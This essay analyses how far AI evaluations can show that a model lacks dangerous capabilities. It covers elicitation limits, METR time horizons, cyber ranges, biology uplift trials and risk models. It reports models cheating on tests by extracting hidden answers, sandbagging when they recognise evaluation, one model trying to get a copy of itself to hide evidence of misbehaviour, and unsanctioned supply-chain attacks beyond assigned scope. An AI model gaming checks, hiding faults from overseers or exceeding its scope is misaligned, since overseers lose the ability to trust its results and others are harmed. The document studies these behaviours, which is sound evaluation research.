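*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first succeeded 5% of the time on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. Its success rate rose to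 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. A regulator who had read only the first result would have thought the model posed almost no risk of this kind.

That was two years ago, and the first test was probably weak. More recent models still gain a good deal simply from extra attempts. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2%. If a rule required safeguards at 60%, whether Sol needed them would depend on how many attempts the evaluators allowed.

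Fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can also raise scores, but the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite come from research published in 2023, so they are a poor guide to today's gains. Current models have had much more training in using tools, and Barnett and Thiergart thought this might make elicitation easier, though they were very unsure.

### What a run of failures rules out

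Even with perfect elicitation, a limited number of trials leaves room for doubt. Let $p$ be the chance that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one trial. The chance that it fails $n$ independent trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

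The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 390 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

An evaluation can miss rare successes that attackers would get, because attackers can try more often than evaluators do. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, an evaluator who runs 30 trials has a 74% chance of seeing no successes. A group that makes 1,000 attempts should still expect about ten successes. Whether those ten do any damage depends on the task. An attacker may be able to tell at once that a computer break-in has worked, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not know which of a thousand sets of instructions is right.

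The top row is realistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, starts six independent runs of each task. That is enough to measure performance across a large set of tasks, which is METR's purpose, but six failures at one task are compatible with a success rate of more than a third. The full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, including repairs and checks. With 300 runs per task, it would take about 50,000 runs.

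Evaluators cannot get the larger number by pooling tasks, because six runs at each of 50 tasks do not make 300 independent trials. If all SRE-Bench tasks were equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, four independent attempts at a 55.9% success rate would solve $1 - 0.441^4$, or 96% of them. The actual figure was 68.7%, so Sol must fail nearly every time on many tasks. METR found something similar with GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

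In the extreme case, where a model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, repeat runs add no information. Fifty failed tasks then count as 50 trials, not 300, and the upper bound on the share of similar tasks the model can do is 5.8%. This bound holds only if the 50 are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers don't draw their tasks from a standardized set.

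The calculation also assumes a fixed elicitation method. If GPT-4 Turbo had failed 3,000 trials with poor scaffolding, the 0.1% bound would have applied only to the model with that scaffolding. More trials would tighten the bound but would not show how often the model would succeed for someone with better tools.

### Three values for one model

METR's time horizon is a well-known attempt to express what AI agents can do as a single number. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them much faster than the human did.

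A regulator could turn this into a capability threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has one tier for models that succeed at least half the time on realistic machine-learning projects of eight hours or more, and a similar tier for cyberattack tasks. METR offers these tiers as illustrations and does not necessarily endorse them.

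In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Such a run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task without cheating, and the measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these runs.

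| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Against an 8-hour threshold | Against a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Above, but not clearly | Below, but only just at the upper end |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Clearly above | Above, but not clearly |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Above | Above |

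The 40-hour threshold is an invented example representing roughly one working week. Sol exceeds an eight-hour threshold on all three counts, although under the usual method the true value could be lower. Whether it exceeds the 40-hour threshold depends entirely on how the evaluators treat cheating.

Whether fooling the marking program should count as a success depends on the risk being assessed. It shouldn't count if the worry is that a model could carry out long research projects on its own, but if the worry is cyberattacks, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is itself a sign of the dangerous skill. A rule based on time horizons would have to specify how to count such cases before the results came in, or the developer and the regulator would each argue for the count that suited them.

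METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. From these it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, and so did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a sensible way to reason when a direct measurement fails, but it depends on scores from the company that made the model and on having judged the earlier models correctly.

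### The ceiling of a test

Besides the problem of cheating, evaluators have few long tasks. They need tasks that a model fails in order to find the upper limit of its ability. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took humans eight hours or more. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, had already come close to that limit. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few tasks remained that could narrow the upper end of the interval.

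A ceiling like this limits what a test can show about thresholds above it. A test with a 16-hour ceiling can show that a model has passed an eight-hour threshold, but it can't show that a strong model is below a 40-hour threshold. A regulator who needs to show that a model is below 40 hours will get either no answer or an interval so wide that the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

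METR published a new version of its time horizon measurements on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 160 in a little over seven months, so the new tasks may also soon be too short to measure it. The update's full title, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

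### Faulty tests

Some tests are wrong. For example, some in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, which produces false negatives. If 15% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer, a model that can solve 70% of the tasks scores about 60%, and a model that can solve all of them scores 85%. A rule that required safeguards at a score of 90% would therefore never apply.

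A model that saw leaked test questions and their answers in training looks more capable than it is. This error can lead to an unnecessary safeguard, but it doesn't usually lead a regulator to remove one that is needed.

Errors in the human times also affect horizon estimates. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in these times might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A 30% cut would reduce Sol's horizon from 11.3 hours to 7.9, just under the eight-hour line. For the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five, METR thought the correction might instead raise the values by about 20%. A threshold based on uncorrected 80% horizons could therefore miss models that had crossed it.

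A sound test in one field may also be weak evidence about another. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. A low score on visual computer use is genuine, but better vision alone might raise it.

### Models that recognise tests

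Everything so far assumes that the model tries to do well on the test. But a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it does in ordinary use, including by deliberately doing worse. The February progress report from METR (2026) describes this as already a significant challenge for propensity evaluations, and warns that capable models may also hold back on other tests.

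Extra trials can't fix this. Let $r$ be the share of trials in which the model recognises the test and fails deliberately. Its measured success rate is then

$$p_{\text{measured}} = p \times (1 - r)$$

After 300 failures, the upper bound of 1% applies to the measured success rate. If the model holds back in 90% of trials, its true success rate could be as high as 10%. If it holds back in 99%, the true rate could be as high as 100%, so the test doesn't rule out any rate.

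When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This doesn't prove that Sol underperformed on any capability test, but it makes it harder to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the capability.

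OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own tests of Astra's behaviour. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

Evaluators have ways to look for deliberate underperformance. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading, which added to METR's confidence.

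A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only as long as it reflects what the model is doing. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that worse tendencies would also have been visible, and it credited OpenAI for not training the model to make its reasoning look good. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to hide them. A clean record could therefore mean either that a model lacks these faults or that it hides them, and METR thinks outsiders can't tell which without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

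### How far the sceptics' argument goes

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think these problems are fundamental as long as evaluators judge models by their behaviour. They argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's limit. Evaluators may also miss a danger that nobody has thought of. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already noted that models sometimes have capabilities that researchers don't know about, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

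Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. To judge whether criminals can use a model, evaluators only need to be better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities, not to find everything it could do. That is possible in principle if the evaluators can fine-tune the model and remove its refusals while the public can reach it only through a monitored service. The advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights, and a hostile state may be better at elicitation than any evaluator. They also thought it extremely likely that evaluations in 2024 were missing important threats.

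They see no such exception for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because the model may be better at using its abilities than humans are at finding them. Fine-tuning can sometimes make a model use abilities it has withheld, but only where humans can supply examples of good performance, which they cannot do for an attack that no human has discovered.

Failure can still be strong evidence that a capability is absent if the model falls far enough short. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could do programming tasks that took a human about 30 seconds. Better elicitation alone would have had to increase that 960 times to reach eight hours. No known technique comes close, so a regulator could safely have concluded that the model was below an eight-hour threshold. The regulator couldn't safely conclude the same about a model with a measured horizon of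 five hours, because a modest improvement in its tools could take it past eight.

Negative results are therefore convincing for models far below a dangerous level of capability but weak evidence for models near it. This is a problem for second-stage scrutiny, because compute thresholds are meant to pick out the models most likely to be near that level.

### Elicitation standards and margins

One response is to make evaluators try harder and show that they did. METR's example framework would require them to fine-tune the model, test a version that doesn't refuse, and try different scaffolds and tools. Agents would keep running until their performance levels off, or until the computation costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task. The evaluators would check the records of each run for broken tasks and scoring errors.

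The developer would have to disclose whether its staff had spent at least one person-week eliciting complex agent skills, and whether an outsider with a simple scaffold could be expected to match the company's best results. These questions can expose a gap that the outsider would never have noticed, but only if the developer has noticed it. Performance may also have levelled off only because the scaffold has reached its limit, and a better one might raise the score again.

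Developers can allow for the remaining uncertainty with a safety margin, applying safeguards somewhat below the level considered dangerous. METR's framework suggests basing the allowance for weak elicitation on past experience. If better tools had typically tripled the time horizon of earlier models, a developer with an eight-hour threshold would apply safeguards at 2 hours and 40 minutes. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the safeguards would start nearly six months earlier.

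The size of such a margin is hard to choose. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose fourteenfold with better scaffolding, and a margin that large would lower a 50% threshold to 3.5%, which many harmless models would cross. A margin can be kept reasonably small only if the first round of testing leaves little to discover later, so a margin can't replace a standard for elicitation.

Evaluators can also compare a new model with an older one that has been widely used without trouble. If the new model scores no higher, it is probably no more dangerous. METR notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors than the scores themselves, since models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. METR's framework would allow lighter testing on this basis, provided that nothing else about the new model suggests more risk. This method doesn't help with a model that is more capable than all the others.

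### Testing again

A negative result also goes out of date, because the same weights can become more capable with a better scaffold and developers keep training their models. METR's framework therefore calls for lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute and after each stage of post-training. It also suggests testing before a model gets new tools or more teams gain access to it. A full assessment would follow whenever the model's capabilities changed materially.

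How often models need to be tested depends on how fast they improve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a METR finding from November that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If testing every six months was adequate at the old pace, the new pace would require testing about every three months, or every two to four months given the interval.

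Regular tests would catch a dangerous ability that develops gradually or follows a recognisable warning sign, such as a milder form of the same ability. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such signs will always come first. A single improvement in training could produce the milder ability and the dangerous one together, and then even frequent tests would give no warning. The tests would still find the dangerous ability before release, which is early enough to prevent most misuse if the weights are secure, but may be too late if the danger comes from the model's use inside the company.

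### Missing prerequisites

Evaluators can sometimes rule out a dangerous capability without testing for it directly, if the model clearly lacks a simpler ability that the capability requires. METR makes a cautious version of this argument in its framework when it notes that strategic sabotage of a developer's work is thought to require high reliability on long projects.

If a project has 50 steps and any mistake makes the project fail, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a probability of $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of completing it. Single steps are short and inexpensive to test, so evaluators can run them thousands of times and get a tight bound on the model's reliability. But a small improvement in reliability can overturn the conclusion that the model would probably fail. At 99% per step, the probability of completing the project rises to 61%, and a model that can notice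 and correct its mistakes may do better still.

The argument also depends on the claim that the ability is required. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If doing AI research without human help requires this kind of judgement, current models can't do it, unless better elicitation would bring out that judgement.

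But people can supply what a model lacks. In the same month, METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and attributed most of the acceleration as of October to AI, with human researchers still in control. AI had a large effect despite its missing judgement because the researchers supplied that judgement. Similarly, a model that can't handle laboratory equipment may still help someone who can misuse it, which is why evaluators run human uplift trials as well as testing models alone. Arguing that a risk is absent because a prerequisite is missing is safest when neither the model nor its user can get round the gap. METR's framework leaves nuclear weapons out of its risk tiers because the materials are extremely hard to obtain and a model's advice doesn't change that.

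## Whether test results predict harm

A regulator who knew exactly what a model could do would still have to estimate how much harm to expect from it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that current evaluations measure capabilities without connecting them to real-world consequences.

### Risk modelling

Risk modelling tries to make that connection. The modeller writes out the events that lead from someone getting access to a model to someone suffering harm, estimates each one with and without the model, and takes the difference. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first divides a field such as cyberattacks into separate scenarios, since extortion and spying involve different steps. For each type of cyberattack, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses four factors,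 which in the simplest case multiply:

$$\text{expected harm} = A \times n \times p \times H$$

$A$ is the number of attackers, $n$ the number of attacks each launches in a year, $p$ the chance that an attack succeeds, and $H$ the harm a successful attack causes. If an attack succeeds only when every step does, $p$ is the product of the steps' chances of success.

As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten hospitals a year, and a successful attack costs a hospital $10 million. The table shows what happens if a model makes the groups better at a given step of an attack.

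| | No model | Model helps take over servers | Model helps avoid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Take over the main servers | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Avoid detection until the attack is finished | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Destroy the backups | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All four steps | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Successful attacks a year | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Expected harm a year | $30 million | $60 million | $300 million |

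An evaluation of the second step, taking over servers, would show the success rate rising from 30% to 60%. Successful attacks would also double, but only from 3 to 6 a year out of a thousand attempts, because hospital security teams still catch 95% of the intruders who get that far. Since detection is the bottleneck, a model that took over servers every time would raise the total to only 10 a year, whereas one that helped attackers stay hidden half the time would raise it to 30. A test score therefore predicts harm best when the test covers the bottleneck step.

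A model can also change the other factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* distinguishes between a higher success rate, more attacks, and the ability to attack richer or better-defended victims. If a model let each group attack a hundred hospitals a year instead of ten, successful attacks would rise tenfold even though $p$ stayed the same. An evaluation that measured only the success rate would not detect this increase.

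AI's history is too short to provide most of these numbers, so modellers ask experts to estimate them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adapts the Delphi method, in which experts usually give separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. The American nuclear regulator also uses expert estimates to judge the risks of power plants.

Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. When a model changes only $p$, the ratio of expected harm with and without the model is more reliable, because the other three factors cancel out. A regulator can therefore be more confident that a model doubles the expected harm than that it adds $30 million a year. But the regulator needs the dollar figure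 to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that score well on biology tests also give people practical help. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

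Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling.

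So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, which suggests smaller benefits.

Models look far more dangerous on written tests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices using models scored 28%, and recent models alone scored 55 to 61%. These figures come from different studies, but the gap between the last two suggests that novices don't benefit from much of a model's ability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph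 for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

One explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill and judgement that text can't teach, which better models would not change much. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, which *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found by examining the participants' conversations. Better models can fix wrong advice, and the analysis shows its accuracy rising between mid-2025 and 2026. The trial's models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so its estimate of 1.4 may well be too low for current models.

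Most of the newer evidence doesn't cover laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. That figure covers only work done at a computer, so a regulator shouldn't multiply the chance of a successful attack by it. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Half the participants in Hong's trial came from biological fields, and Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that experience changed how much the models helped, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and few participants had much experience.

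In November the AI company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small trial of its model Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but this is a strong conclusion to draw from a few participants, one of them a significant outlier. The trial also compared the two models only with each other, so it can't show what either adds to a web search. A regulator who always compared a new model with the previous one could approve a long series of small increases without measuring the total. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials.

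The British government was more confident about practical help in December 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. The announcement gives no study design or figures for that claim, so the randomized trial is better evidence for mid-2025 models. But the trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, either of which could be the bottleneck in a real attack.

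### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on practice networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

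A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck. But the later version also finished a second range that the earlier one had failed to finish.

The attacker starts inside these networks, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In the hospital example, such a test would cover the second step and skip the first and third, including the bottleneck. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

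AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models solved it 11 and 12 times, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

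Zero Energy still had no security team watching for intruders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organizations rely partly on cloud services.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Simulations can also make attacks look harder than they are. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh said the practice network may be more secure than many real ones.

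The cost of the runs may matter as much as the success rate. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker with $1 million could pay for almost 6,000 runs. If only 1% of them worked against real networks, the attacker would still achieve about 60 break-ins. But the attacker would need unrestricted access to a comparable model and enough suitable targets.

Both fields also offer some evidence on how far regulators can trust the expert estimates in a risk model. Before the biology trial, a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much models would help. In cybersecurity, experts underestimated the models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero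 Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Astra, released that September, solved it. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but errors in both directions make it hard to correct expert estimates by adding a margin in one direction.

### From a tendency to a rate of harm

A further problem with propensity results is that what a model tends to do depends on its situation. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by putting models in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They counted how often a model went beyond its assigned targets and tried to insert malicious code into an outside software project.

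Astra went that far in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so the true rates in these exercises may be higher. These are not rates for ordinary use, because Souly and colleagues used scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block it.

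A regulator needs at least three more figures to estimate the number of incidents from the 29.2% rate. Suppose customers give Astra 100 million tasks a year, one task in 10,000 resembles the test, and the classifiers stop 99% of attempts. Astra would make about 2,900 attempts a year, and about 29 would get through. At Sol's rate, about 6 would get through. If only one task in a million resembled the test, Astra would cause an incident about once every three years. Probably nobody outside the company knows whether one in 10,000 or one in a million is closer to the truth.

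The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. This sixfold drop is larger than the gap between Astra and Sol, although the two comparisons use different sets of scenarios. How carefully a customer writes instructions may therefore matter about as much as which model they choose.

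Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave that as a reason for attacking. If it meant this, it might behave better on real networks. Souly and colleagues still found the results concerning, partly because Astra also attacked a target that it had described as likely to be real. In one AISI exercise, agents running other models took unsanctioned action on the live internet, not in a simulation, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's November follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), left Astra out of one comparison because the model was too aware of being in a simulation for the researchers to trust the results.

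In its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, however, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions that nobody had authorized, such as making unapproved purchases or getting round controls. Both findings can be true, because Astra may be safer for booking travel but riskier in hacking exercises. A single propensity score therefore can't rank the two models for every use.

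### How much weight to give capability

The reasons for relying on capability are mainly practical. Evaluators can measure it before release, while the number of criminals who will try to misuse a model and the quality of their victims' defences are hard to know even afterwards. Capability also changes much faster than these other factors. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and by September OpenAI had released a model that could solve a network on which Sol always failed. Hospital security changes much less in three months. When risk rises suddenly, a new capability is the most likely cause, and Haigh advised organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

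The opposing view is that users, defences and deployment decide how much harm follows. Astra shows why deployment matters. At the end of 2026, an ordinary customer who wants to use it for a cyberattack has to get past OpenAI's refusals and monitoring. Haigh expects models with published weights to reach comparable abilities during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that they trail the leading models by four to six months. Anyone could then run those models without a developer watching, so more attackers could use the ability even though the test score would be the same.

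The context in which a model is offered probably predicts how much harm will result better than its capability does, though capability is probably the better guide to when risk is changing. A regulator could reasonably rank two models by capability if their developers offered them in the same way to the same kinds of customers. It would be a mistake to compare a restricted model with a freely downloadable one on test scores alone, because the downloadable model might easily do more damage even if it is weaker. A very low score is useful however a model is offered, since access to a model that can't do a task doesn't help anyone do it.

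### Harms that come from scale

Capability tests are much less useful for predicting harms that build up through ordinary use. The Code of Practice specifies four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Bias and mass reliance on a model are not on that list. For bias, the number of users can matter more than the model's ability, as Röttger and colleagues argued when they proposed reach as a criterion.

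Tests can also miss rare errors that cause harm when many people rely on the same model. Suppose 50 million people each ask a model one health question a month, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. That makes 5,000 dangerous answers a month, yet an evaluator who tried 300 questions would have a 97% chance of seeing none. People who use the same model may also receive the same wrong answer, so their doctors could have to deal with the same mistake in many patients at once.

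A more capable model could even increase the total number of dangerous answers. If it halved the error rate and people responded by asking three times as many questions, dangerous answers would rise to 7,500 a month. Good answers would roughly triple, so the change might still be worthwhile. Judging that requires data on how many people use the model, what they ask and whether they check the answers, most of which becomes available only after release.

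## Who should evaluate, with what access, and when

The developer holds most of the evidence about a model's risks and runs most of the tests. It can test faster than anyone else because its staff already have the weights, training records and computers, and can start during training. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies look for dangerous abilities in areas such as weapons and hacking. The methods are changing quickly, and each company makes many of the detailed choices itself.

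### Four possible testers

An evaluator's scoring choices can decide the result. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested Astra's capabilities, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. It scores 70% by OpenAI's method and 40% if refusals count as failures. If safeguards apply at 50%, a developer could avoid them by counting refusals as failures. OpenAI chose the more cautious method, but another company might not.

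Outsiders can also catch weak reasoning. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had a section on the risks of AI automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem, METR thought, was that a survey on model use gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Anthropic's conclusion may still have been right, but the review made it easier for readers to judge.

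External evaluators usually have much less access and information than the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An experiment described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* suggests how much access can matter. Researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors who had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only send the model questions, which is all most outside auditors can do, did not.

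How much time evaluators have also matters. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They spent six days there over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after flagging gaps in the data. In a separate exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

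In both cases the company decided who got access. A public institute has its own budget and staff, so it depends less on the developer's goodwill, but it may still need the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a successful case. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, got early access to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new security flaws and used them in an attack that worked about half the time. But Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI, the British institute, access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

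A regulator with a legal right to test a model doesn't need consent. But the AI Office had apparently not used its right under Article 92 by early December 2026, so nobody knows how long such an evaluation would take.

| Who tests | Independence | Expertise | Access | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Knows the model best, but may share its colleagues' blind spots | Everything | Cheapest and fastest |
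| External evaluators the developer picks | Partial | Strong, but few teams | Whatever the developer grants | Days to months; the developer or donors pay |
| A public institute, by agreement | High, though the developer can refuse next time | Strong, especially in security | Negotiated | Taxpayers pay; timing depends on the developer |
| The regulator, by right | Highest | Few staff, but can appoint experts | Can demand the weights and source code | Probably slowest, because legal steps come first |

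The developer is best placed to run frequent, routine tests. Outside evaluators are most useful for checking the results that the developer has the strongest incentive to get wrong, such as a finding that a valuable model needs no further safeguards.

### The EU's rule on external evaluators

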